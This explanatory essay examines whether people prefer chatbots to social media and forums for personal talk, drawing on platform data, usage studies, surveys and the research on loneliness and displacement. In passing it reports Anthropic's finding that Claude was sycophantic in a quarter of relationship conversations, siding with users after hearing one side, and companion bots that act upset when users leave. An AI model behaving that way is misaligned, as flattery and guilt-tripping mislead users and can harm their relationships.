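# Do people prefer talking to chatbots over social media and forums, and what does that say about online social life?

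## How people talk on social media and forums, and what chatbots add

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to write plausible replies to almost anything. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. By August 2026 more than 1 billion people were using it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Most of what they type concerns practical tasks such as homework, recipes and emails to landlords, but some of it is talk that they might once have posted online or taken to a friend. Researchers now study whether people prefer chatbots for that kind of talk and, if so, how this affects their contact with one another.

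Someone lying awake at midnight because a partner has gone quiet after an argument could post on a relationship forum, message a friend, scroll through social media or talk to a chatbot. Anyone can read the forum post, and several strangers may answer it by morning, or nobody may. The message reaches only the friend, who knows the couple, is probably asleep, and may ask about the argument again next week. Social media is available immediately and the person doesn't have to explain anything, but scrolling through videos doesn't get them a reply. A chatbot answers within seconds, for as long as the person wants to keep typing. Other users can't see the conversation, although the company that runs the chatbot normally keeps a record of it.

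The person can also tell nobody, so a conversation with a chatbot doesn't always replace one with a human. It is a substitution if the person would otherwise have talked to the friend or the forum, and an addition if they would otherwise have told nobody.

### Forums, feeds and private messages

Forums bring strangers together to talk about particular subjects. Reddit, one of the largest, has over 100,000 active communities and more than 95 million daily users, who write under aliases, according to Coyne's *Mining Reddit*. One newly joined member's impression is that posts have no guarantee of being read, and that replies, if they come, tend to take hours or days and vary in quality. Coyne gives no count of unanswered posts, and the odds of a reply must differ a good deal between a busy general community and a small one.

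Forums do offer disagreement. Coyne gives the example of a user who had come to rely on ChatGPT for advice about life decisions and relationships, and who posted to ask for "real human opinions" on whether this had gone too far. The thread ran to about 7,500 words. Some commenters warned of dependence or compared the habit to losing the ability to read a map. Others thought that writing to a chatbot helped a person think, much as a diary does. One talked to ChatGPT about everything, every day, and saw nothing wrong with it. A chatbot can list several points of view if asked, but the list doesn't come from people who hold those views and will come back to defend them. It is also a little telling that this user took the question to a forum despite having a chatbot at hand.

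A feed is a stream of posts that the platform selects for each user. Older feeds were a loose sort of conversation. A friend posted a photograph, a few dozen acquaintances saw it, and some of them commented, but nobody in particular had to answer. In a private message, the sender picks the recipient and the recipient knows it, so silence means something and a kind answer leaves the sender slightly obliged to return the kindness. A group chat falls between the two, with an audience small enough that everyone knows who is reading.

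Starting a conversation on social media or a forum takes effort, and the person who starts it has to wait for replies, risks being judged or ignored, and is expected to give something back. Together, these burdens make up the friction of a conversation. Talking to a chatbot involves very little friction, which is why some argue that it could crowd out conversation between people.

### How much conversation the large platforms still carry

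A lawsuit has produced unusually detailed figures on what people do on Facebook and Instagram. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, sued Meta, which owns both apps, alleging that it held an illegal monopoly over social networking among friends. To decide whether such a market still existed, the judge had to establish how much of the apps' use still involved friends. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that in January 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Friends' original posts made up fewer than 15% of the posts in Facebook's main feed and 5% of those in Instagram's. Most of what people saw instead was short videos by strangers, which an algorithm picks for each viewer.

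Between January 2023 and January 2025, the share of time people spent viewing friends' posts fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram, implying starting shares of roughly 22% and 11%.

Meta had an interest in these figures, because its defence that it competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's attention was stronger if its apps had less to do with friends. But the FTC's own exhibits point the same way. In one internal Instagram document, staff complained that they were running out of posts from friends and family to show people. A bigger problem is that the figures are shares of time, so they fall when people watch an extra hour of video, even if they look at just as many friends' posts. Time also doesn't measure how much an exchange matters, since messages that settle a quarrel may take only two minutes of an evening otherwise spent watching clips.

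Some of the lost conversation has moved out of public view. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that users had become far less likely to post publicly and now mostly share things in private messages, to one friend or to a group chat. One cause was the spread of smartphones, from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, which made it easy to text a handful of close friends instead of addressing a thousand acquaintances. Lists of online friends also went stale as they filled up with people from old schools and summer camps, and public posting came to feel less normal. With fewer friends' posts to show, the platforms filled feeds with strangers' videos, which made users even more reluctant to post.

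People were already posting less in public before ChatGPT existed. Meta's executives were writing to each other about stale friend lists in April 2022, and the judge relied partly on a 2021 Instagram planning document to trace the shift away from public posting. Any estimate of chatbots' effect that uses post counts after 2022, including forum posts, has to allow for this earlier decline.

British figures suggest that the retreat has continued. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 and over in the autumn of 2025. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 49% of adult social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom changed its survey method between the two surveys and treats the trend as indicative only, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The 2025 figure is more reliable,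 and it means that about half of the people on social media mostly watch. Ofcom also interviews about 20 people at length every year. Some of them had stopped posting, and others had switched to posts that disappear after a while.

At the same time, the share of adults who worry that their posts could cause them problems later rose from 43% to 49% in a year, and the share of social media users who think the platforms are good for their mental health fell from 42% to 36%. Neither question measures hostility. For example, someone who has never received an unkind reply may still worry that a future employer will see an old post.

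Other signs look healthier. Ofcom found that 89% of adult internet users, and 97% of those aged 16 to 34, are still on at least one social media platform. More than 3 billion people use Facebook each month. According to the judge, friends remain an important part of both Meta's apps, and TikTok, which became popular for strangers' videos, has been adding friend lists and messages. A good deal of contact now consists only of sending a friend a video, which takes one tap.

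People still keep in touch online, but they make fewer semi-public posts, the kind addressed to everyone they know and to nobody in particular. Such a post was once a fairly easy way to say at midnight that something was wrong. Someone who no longer posts that way must choose a friend to wake, write to strangers, or keep quiet. A chatbot is an alternative to those three options, so comparing it only with the sociable Facebook of 2012 would be a mistake.

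### Assistants, companions, and how much of the talk is personal

Two kinds of chatbot are in wide use, and findings about one often don't apply to the other. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini do many jobs, and some people also talk to them about personal matters. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used paid Replika accounts for its simulated users, and each account could be set to "boyfriend" or "girlfriend". People usually open Replika for company, while those who open ChatGPT usually want something else but may stay to talk. The two kinds overlap, since a user can give an assistant a name and treat it as a companion without changing any setting.

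The largest study of what people type into an assistant is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI. They took a representative sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and used a language model to sort the messages by topic, with up to ten earlier messages as context. No human read the messages. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80%, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. Games and role-play made up another 0.4%, according to United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is more than 45 million.

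Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the share of work messages kept falling through December 2025. The word "personal" can be misleading here, because in these counts it covers any message unrelated to work, including a request for a lasagne recipe.

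OpenAI's "expressing" category comes closer to conversation. *Signals individual data* (2026) defines it as messages in which the user voices views or feelings and wants neither information nor action in return. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put these at 11% of messages, against 49% for asking and 40% for doing. The 11% is higher than the 1.9% for relationships partly because the two labels cover different messages. "Should I text her tomorrow?" is about a relationship but counts as asking because it is a question. A joke about the weather counts as expressing but isn't about relationships. Messages about sleep or stress may be classified as health advice, which belongs to practical guidance. The 1.9% is therefore better read as a count of one topic than as a count of everyone who wanted somebody to talk to.

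Anthropic's figures for Claude are similar. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of conversations as affective, meaning personal exchanges in which an emotional or psychological need brings the user to Claude. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a wider category, people asking what they themselves should do. It took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that about 6% fit the category. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, and 12% about relationships, so relationships accounted for around 0.7% of all the conversations. Because the two studies counted different things, the difference between 2.9% and 6% doesn't measure growth.

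Social use of chatbots looks more common when we count people instead of messages. If someone asks ChatGPT for forty recipes and once for comfort, 2.4% of their requests are social, but they still count as a social user. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations they collected, but only 20.2% of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes, so about four in five had.

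Surveys of the general public give lower numbers, as expected, since they include lighter users. In the UK, Ofcom found that 54% of adults use AI tools and that 12% of those users, or about one in fifteen of all adults, use them for conversation. Among users aged 25 to 34, 19% did. Some people Ofcom interviewed at length had asked a chatbot for advice on a breakup or kept one running for company while they worked from home.

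*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) is at the upper end of the estimates. 300 ChatGPT users requested their data under European law and gave the researchers their histories, which contained 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. When asked what they mainly used ChatGPT for, 46% included entertainment and casual conversation. The histories show that more of the participants treated ChatGPT as a companion over time, and that those conversations grew longer. The researchers recruited through a paid survey site and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the sample leans heavily towards enthusiasts. It was also 61% men. The researchers used a language model to classify when participants were treating ChatGPT as a companion. However, the histories date from before anyone asked for them, so people were not performing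 for a study when they wrote them.

Discussion of emotional chatbot use has also grown. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0% of all posts on r/ChatGPT, the Reddit community for its users, and that posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to 3.8% in April 2025. In the study, both trends shifted around 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, a noticeably warmer model. These figures measure what people choose to post about, and people are less likely to post about routine uses such as getting a recipe. They are therefore weak evidence of how much emotional use there is, and somewhat better evidence that it has increased.

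None of these counts show whether chatbot conversations replace other conversations or add to them. In Anthropic's study of guidance, 22% of people mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources online, and some told Claude they were using it because they could not reach or afford a professional. The other 78% may have had nobody else to ask, or may have seen no reason to mention anyone. The researchers acknowledge that transcripts don't show whom people would have asked instead.

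### Four things that "prefer" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether people prefer chatbots comes from running together four different questions.

Stated preferences are the choices people say they would make when surveyed. When Karnam and colleagues asked participants how they like to find information, 60% named AI tools and 40% named search engines. Answers like these are easy to collect and cover situations that researchers cannot stage in a laboratory. But respondents have to imagine the choice, and they usually picture a friend who is awake, patient and free to talk. They may also be embarrassed to tell a researcher that they would choose a chatbot.

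Actual choice is what people pick when they must take one option and then receive it, or what they choose in ordinary life. Measuring it doesn't require people to imagine talking to a friend, but circumstances affect the result. Someone who opens ChatGPT at midnight may much prefer talking to a friend, but the friend is asleep. Their behaviour shows what they chose under that night's conditions, which were different for the chatbot and the friend.

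Experienced quality is how people rate a reply or conversation afterward, including whether they enjoyed it and felt heard. Researchers can also try to infer it from the text. A group at the University of Oxford did this with roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, and its early results appear in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). Users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, and the overall pattern of enjoyment, absorption and frustration closely resembled that of everyday web browsing. If that holds up, talking to an assistant feels more like browsing the web than spending time with a friend. However, these results rely on Claude's interpretation of the transcripts, not on ratings from the users.

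Conversations can also be judged by whether they leave people better off later, such as less lonely after a month or on better terms with a partner. A pleasant conversation may not do this. Anthropic checked its guidance conversations for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts warrant, and found it in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships. In a typical case, Claude heard one side of the story and agreed that the other person was in the wrong. The user may well rate that conversation highly and then send a message that makes the quarrel worse. Newer models do better. In Anthropic's stress tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the version before it. The company did not measure whether anybody's relationship got better or worse as a result.

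The four can differ for the same person on the same night. Our insomniac might say in a survey that a friend is always better, open the chatbot anyway, rate the conversation highly, and be no less lonely a month later. The survey would accurately record a stated preference for people, while the usage log would accurately record a choice to use the chatbot.

### How researchers measure loneliness

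Loneliness is the felt gap between the social contact a person has and the contact they want, so it is different from being alone. A student in a crowded hall of residence may be much lonelier than a widower with one good friend. Researchers therefore use a questionnaire to measure the feeling and record the amount of contact separately, for instance as the number of people someone talked to that day or the time they spent socialising. Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds of measure from the same participants.

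The best known questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. A typical item is "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" In the three-item short form, people also report how often they feel left out and isolated from others. They answer each item "hardly ever", "some of the time" or "often", for 1, 2 or 3 points, so totals run from 3 to 9. The long form has twenty items with four possible answers each, and its totals run from 20 to 80. Neither form uses the word "lonely" in its questions, which helps because many people dislike applying it to themselves.

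Chatbots make one of these items harder to interpret. A devoted Replika user who thinks of the chatbot as a companion may honestly answer that they hardly ever lack companionship, which lowers their loneliness score even though they have not spoken to anyone new. The score alone can't show whether the chatbot has relieved their loneliness or the questionnaire is flawed, because that depends on what one thinks companionship is. This is a good reason to report the separate count of human contact alongside the score.

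Because studies use different scales, a drop of two points in one cannot be set beside a drop of two points in another. Researchers get around this with a standardised effect, which divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

standardised effect = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

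If scores on the twenty-item scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of one point, as if everyone in one group had moved one answer by one step. An effect of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

We can also picture these effects by drawing one person at random from each group. With no effect, the person from one group would be less lonely than the person from the other 50 times in 100. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 raises that to about 53 times in 100, and an effect of 0.5 raises it to about 64. Someone who met both groups wouldn't notice the smaller difference but might notice the larger one.

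Zhao and colleagues, for example, asked one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and another to do so for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and in a follow-up survey two weeks later the difference was 0.16. On the imaginary 60-point scale above, those are differences of 1 point and 1.6 points. Small average effects can still matter when a billion people use the product, and they can include much larger changes in some people. If nine people in ten did not change and the tenth became less lonely by one standard deviation, the average effect would also be 0.1.

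## The argument that easy chatbot conversation replaces weakened human contact

The usual worry about chatbots and online social life comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Human contact online has weakened.
2. A chatbot removes most of the friction of a conversation.
3. People tend to take the easier option.
4. The easier option lacks something they need from other people.

If all four claims are true, people will drift apart without deciding to and end up lonelier. If people don't take the easier option, chatbots only add to the conversations people already have. If the easier option lacks nothing important, chatbots may well replace people, but this does little harm.

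The figures for Facebook, Instagram and posting in Britain support a limited version of the claim that contact has weakened. People share fewer posts with everyone they know, but private messages and group chats remain popular.

### Who makes the argument

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, was making versions of this argument before chatbots could converse well. In *Alone Together* (2011), she argued that people had gained connectedness but lost something from their social lives. An excerpt published with WBUR's *MIT Professor Calls For Facing The True Costs Of Technology* (2011) describes two kinds of substitution. Sociable robots, which were mostly toy pets at the time, stood in for living companions, while phones replaced meetings with messages. These trends could still look separate because a toy pet couldn't converse like a friend. Chatbots combine them by putting an artificial companion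 on the same phone as friends' messages.

Turkle now describes social media as the "gateway drug" to artificial intimacy. In an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, she argued that social media taught people to turn to a screen when they felt sad or bored, and that they now turn to chatbots in the same way. People tell her they like chatbot friendships because they involve no second-guessing and no fear of being left behind. The Harvard Gazette (2023) reported her reply that such difficulties are part of human life, but that promoters of artificial intimacy treat them as flaws.

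Turkle argues that a chatbot doesn't care about its user. A user may have a wonderful conversation with ChatGPT, but it makes no difference to ChatGPT whether they then cook pasta or kill themselves. Her book *Artificial Intimacy*, published in September 2026, adds that people come to accept "pretend empathy" as empathy enough. She told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that they also begin to judge human company by what a chatbot can deliver. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, quotes one user who says that the chatbot supplies most of what they want and that real people now find it harder to meet their expectations. Such accounts are good evidence that this happens, but we can infer little from them about how often. MIT News summarises Turkle as saying that relationships with chatbots can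 be beneficial but may set unrealistic expectations for real ones.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) tested a version of this argument, which it calls social displacement. People who used companion chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing at follow-up. After the researchers adjusted for in-person time, chatbot use had no statistically significant link with wellbeing. If these links are causal, they suggest that chatbot use harms wellbeing mainly by reducing time with others. But someone whose friends have moved away may turn to a chatbot afterwards, which would produce much the same pattern.

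### Zuckerberg's opposing case

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took the opposing view in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Like Turkle, he thinks people have less connection than they want and feel alone more often than they would like. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen. But he thought AI would "probably not" replace contact in person, because physical company is better when people can get it. On this account, chatbots mostly fill time that people would otherwise spend without company, so they add to human contact rather than replace it.

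Zuckerberg's figure for how many friends Americans have is probably a little off. Quartz suggests that it came from a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, in which 40% of American adults had three friends or fewer and 38% had five or more. That would put the typical adult at about four. The correction doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that people want more friends than they have. A bigger problem is that the unmet demand he describes is for friends, and it doesn't follow that a chatbot meets it.

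Zuckerberg also argued that people know what is valuable in their own lives, and that when a designer thinks a use is bad and the user thinks it is good, the user is usually right. Patel wondered whether heavy TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend there, and Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want. They disagreed about whether someone's choice to open an app shows that the app is good for them.

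The displacement argument doesn't account for people who use chatbots to prepare for human contact. Zuckerberg said that many people use Meta's chatbot to prepare for a hard conversation with a girlfriend or a boss. A woman interviewed for *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who use an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul, described hers as a way to practise dating and become more confident in real life.

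Meta would profit from AI friends, and Turkle responds that technology companies worsen a problem and then offer more technology as the cure. Meta's own feeds now carry few posts from friends, which gives her criticism some support. Justin McLeod, chief executive of the dating app Hinge, compared AI friends to fatty food, according to Fortune (2025). He has a commercial interest too, since his company depends on people continuing to want relationships with each other.

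### Four frictions and what users say about them

Waiting is the most obvious friction. A teenager who needs help now may first have to get a parent's permission to see a counsellor and then wait for an appointment. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of people who use AI for companionship, compared an hour of therapy every other week with a chatbot that would talk for hours. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, includes someone with odd working hours who usually came home to nobody and had begun to look forward to the chatbot instead. On most evenings, that person had no company at home for the chatbot to replace.

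For people in distress, however, concern about other people's reactions may matter more than waiting. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental-health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of these, 62% said they did not want to burden or worry another person, and fear of judgement or misunderstanding came next. By comparison, 31% said they couldn't afford professional help, and about 29% said it wasn't available soon enough. When participants named their single most important reason, 49% gave one that concerned other people's reactions and 19% gave a practical barrier to care. Among all participants, 71% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

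Fear of judgement takes two forms. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to chatbots in a mental-health crisis, includes an LGBTQ+ respondent who had not come out, lived somewhere homophobic, and so had good reason to keep quiet. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study, felt judged by real people "even though they're not judging", but felt no shame with a chatbot. Kinder friends would help the first person but might do nothing for the second.

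People who fear being a burden often have someone to talk to. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so at least one participant in five cited burden without reporting that they lacked someone. One person in *Engagement-Optimized Care* said that friends get "fatigued" by constant complaining and didn't want to spend time with them venting. Another knew that people who love you won't see you as a burden, but still didn't want to be one. These people are replacing human contact out of consideration for their friends, which doesn't fit Zuckerberg's picture of people turning to chatbots because they are short of friends. It also means the friend never gets to decide whether they would have minded. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, the share who didn't want to burden another person was lower, at 26%. Both surveys covered people in serious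 distress, so neither percentage applies to someone who just wants to complain about a colleague.

Chatbot users also don't have to give anything back. One of the participants surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues expected people to want something useful in return for emotional support. A woman in *Fast-Food Intimacy* felt she had to be "gentle" with friends but could show the AI her negative side without consequences. Another found it "quicker and more convenient" than friends. On a bad night, having to ask how a friend is can feel like too much. But a friend who takes a call at midnight may feel free to make one next month, and such exchanges are a large part of friendship. Someone who talks to a chatbot instead misses the chance to help somebody in return.

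Talking to chatbots has its own difficulties. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81% of respondents had received generic or repetitive responses, and one participant felt worse when ChatGPT did not retain what they had told it. Some companion chatbots also recreate the obligations users came to escape. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* described a character that acts upset when told the user will be away for a while.

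What a chatbot writes may also affect whether the user then talks to a person. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants whose chatbots suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional help showed no such link, although nearly everyone approved of them. Encouragement to keep talking to the chatbot was weakly associated with using AI in place of human support. These links don't prove that the chatbot's wording made the difference, because people with a trusted friend may mention that friend more often and so prompt the suggestion.

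### A small model of the choice

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how the frictions work together. Suppose a person at midnight compares two options by what each is worth to them, on a scale where telling nobody is worth 0:

chatbot = benefit − cost = 5 − 1 = 4

forum post = chance of a good reply × value of that reply − cost = 0.5 × 9 − 2 = 2.5

The person picks the chatbot, although a good human reply would be worth nearly twice as much as the chatbot's. This choice is rational because a good human reply is uncertain and asking for one is harder. The forum would be the better choice only if the chance of a good reply were more than two in three.

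Without the chatbot, this person would have posted, because posting is worth 2.5 to them and telling nobody is worth 0. The chatbot conversation is therefore a substitution. Now suppose the subject is embarrassing, so that the burden of posting is 5 instead of 2. The post is then worth 0.5 × 9 − 5 = −0.5, so the person would have told nobody without a chatbot, and the chatbot conversation is an addition.

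Now suppose the model includes a friend. A good talk with the friend is worth 10, but we subtract 3 for the downsides of calling, mostly worry about being a burden. At lunchtime the friend answers nine times in ten, so calling is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and beats the chatbot. At midnight the friend answers three times in ten, so calling is worth 0, even though the person values the friend just as much. A midnight conversation with a chatbot can also make the problem feel less pressing. If talking to the friend the next day is then worth only 3, calling at lunchtime is worth 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, and the person never tells the friend about the problem. The chatbot conversation has then replaced one with the friend, even though it took place while the friend was asleep.

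In this model, one person's choice can also affect others. A livelier forum might have 100 members and a 0.8 chance of a good reply. For 70 members, the burden of posting is 2 points, so a post is worth 0.8 × 9 − 2 = 5.2 and they prefer the forum to a chatbot, which is worth 4. The other 30 are shyer and their burden is 4, so a post is worth only 3.2 to them. When chatbots arrive, the shy members leave, and each gains 0.8. If losing their replies to other people's posts lowers the chance of a good reply to 0.6, a post is worth only 3.4 to the remaining members, so they leave too, and each ends up with 4 instead of 5.2. In total, the shy members gain 24 points and the others lose 84, even though everyone chose the better option available to them at each step.

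A forum could instead improve if the people who leave mostly asked questions rather than answered them, because those who still answer would have fewer posts to get through. The chance of a good reply might then rise to 0.9, making a post worth 6.1. According to an opinion article in The Star, *What happens to online discussion forums when AI is the first place people turn?*, private, instant answers weaken the incentive to post and reply, which reduces give and take, but the communities that last may become more selective and care more about lived experience. The effect on a real forum depends a good deal on whether the people who leave were the ones answering questions.

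The numbers so far describe what each option feels worth at midnight, and Turkle's complaint is that people leave something out. Suppose a good human reply also brings a benefit worth 4 that the person doesn't count, such as a stranger who asks next week how things went, or practice at asking for help. The post is then really worth 0.5 × 13 − 2 = 4.5, more than the chatbot, and the person has chosen wrongly by their own standards. Zuckerberg's view is, in effect, that such omissions are rare. Turkle would add that using chatbots changes the numbers. If a patient chatbot makes human replies seem slow and grudging, a good reply may come to feel worth 7 instead of 9, and a post would then feel worth only 1.5. Talking to a chatbot once would then make the person more likely to choose one again, which is an example of path dependence.

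The model does force a single choice, and real people can ask a chatbot first and post afterwards.

### The earlier dispute about the internet

Researchers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s and 2000s. *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) sets out the two positions. The displacement hypothesis is that talking online takes time away from existing friends, which makes those friendships worse and lowers wellbeing. The stimulation hypothesis is that talking online leads to more time with existing friends and better friendships, which raises wellbeing.

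In *Internet paradox* (1998), the best-known evidence for displacement, Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and grew lonelier and more depressed. This was a paradox because they used the internet heavily for communication, which usually does people good.

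The effects had faded when Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues surveyed people from the original study again in 1998 (*Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, 2001). Heavier use was no longer associated with more loneliness and was now associated with a fall in depressive symptoms. Only a link with stress remained. The team also followed a new group of 406 recent buyers of computers and televisions (*Internet Paradox Revisited*). In this group, heavier users' social circles grew, and they saw slightly more of friends and family face to face. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people got online. But with more use, extraverts became less lonely and introverts became lonelier, a pattern the researchers called "rich get richer".

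Kiesler and colleagues planned an experiment that would give free internet access to half of the households that had bought computers. Within six months, 84% of the other half had gone online anyway, so the researchers could only compare heavier and lighter users.

Norman Nie and Sunshine Hillygus found that internet use at home cut heavily into time with friends and family, while use at work did not, and that weekend use mattered more than weekday use (Stanford GSB, 2002). A later account of this time-diary research, *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* (Nie, Hillygus and Erbring, 2008), added that use at work was associated with less time with colleagues. They called this a "hydraulic" theory, because time spent on one activity has to come from another. The pattern is consistent with the internet taking time from whoever is nearby, but also with people going online on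 a Saturday because nobody is around. Several later national surveys did not find this loss, according to *IT Use and Social/Media Time Displacement*, and some found that internet users had busier social lives even after allowing for income, age and education.

*Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2009) convincingly attributes the change in results to people's friends coming online. None of the participants in the 1998 study had internet access beforehand, and few of the people they knew did, so talking online often meant talking to strangers. By the 2000s, more than four in five adolescents were using instant messaging to talk to existing friends. People also found it easier to confide in friends when typing, because nobody could see their faces, and confiding made the friendships closer. Only talking with existing friends brought these benefits. Talking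 to strangers or browsing alone either had no effect on wellbeing or reduced it.

This explanation doesn't fit chatbots well. Shy teenagers liked instant messaging for some of the reasons people now give for liking chatbots, but they were messaging friends. Telling ChatGPT a secret doesn't lead a friend to confide in return, even if the user's friends also use ChatGPT. Chatbots can stimulate friendship only if users continue the conversation with a person, as those who rehearse a difficult talk presumably do. The finding about television is more encouraging. If time with a chatbot mostly replaces time watching strangers' videos, people lose very little human contact.

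### Which forums would empty first

People who study forums have drawn opposite predictions from this. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) begin by distinguishing between kinds of support. Information, such as how to appeal a parking fine, is just as useful from a machine if it is correct. But someone who writes about a death in the family wants recognition, which is valuable partly because another person chose to give it.

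The fellowship prediction is that communities built on recognition and shared experience will keep their members, because a chatbot can't supply what those members come for. Ibrahim and Zaki attribute this prediction to Burtch, Lee and Chen. The privacy prediction is that the most personal communities will lose members first, because people find it easier to confide in a machine that doesn't judge them. Ibrahim and Zaki trace this one through Gao and Hahn to earlier work by Wester and colleagues.

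Both make sense in the model. If the person mainly wants company, the chatbot's benefit might fall from 5 to 2. The chatbot is then worth 1, and the person posts on the forum, which is worth 2.5. If shame makes posting harder, its burden might rise from 2 to 4. The post is then worth only 0.5, and the person picks the chatbot, which is worth 4. Both may well be true of a forum for the bereaved. The chatbot is then worth 1 and the post 0.5, so a small change in either could reverse the choice.

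One of the women in *Fast-Food Intimacy* had lost her mother to suicide, and the AI gave her steady support in her grief that the people around her could not keep providing. Her case doesn't clearly support the privacy prediction, because her alternative to the AI was people she knew rather than a forum. Members of a forum for people who had lost a parent to suicide might have supported her for longer. Reddit's aliases also remove some of the shame of posting, so the privacy prediction should apply more strongly to posts under a person's real name, such as on Facebook, than to posts on an anonymous forum. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, counts of Reddit posts around ChatGPT's release cannot yet clearly show which prediction is right, because personal and informational communities were already diverging before the release.

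## What people say they prefer in surveys

When pollsters ask people to choose, most say they would rather talk to friends or family than to a chatbot. Between about one in ten and one in four lean towards the chatbot, depending on the question and who answers it. But few surveys offer that choice. Most count how many people have used a chatbot for company or support, which someone may do without preferring it, such as when no friend is available. Hardly any cover social media or forums.

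### Why one survey finds 27% and another 4%

The most reliable American figures come from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. About half (49%) said they use chatbots. When asked, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", 20% of these users said yes to "emotional support or advice" and 8% to "companionship", which is 10% and 4% of all adults.

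One in five adults under 30 uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, well above the average. Teenagers seem to do so less. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports on a separate Pew survey in which 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), an Elon University report, classed 27% of 4,031 adult internet users as "companion users", a much larger number than Pew's survey of adults had found three months earlier. The label covered anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Six were personal: sharing thoughts and experiences, getting personal advice, discussing feelings, finding company when lonely, role-play and romantic chat. The seventh was entertainment, which was by far the most common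 and was enough on its own to qualify someone. Of the companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used the companion app Character.AI.

The two surveys' results are fairly similar when we compare one use at a time. We can multiply the percentages for Elon's companion users by 0.27 to get shares of all adult internet users, and compare those with Pew's shares of all adults.

| Use | Pew, all adults | Elon, companion users | Elon, all adult internet users |
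|---|---|---|---|
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 66% | 18% |
| Advice (Pew's item adds emotional support) | 10% | 38% | 10% |
| Companionship (Elon's item adds "when lonely") | 4% | 20% | 5% |

The 27% figure roughly measures how many people do anything playful or personal with AI, and the 4% figure measures how many say they use it for company. Both can be right, but the 4% figure is much closer to what most readers will imagine when they see the word "companion".

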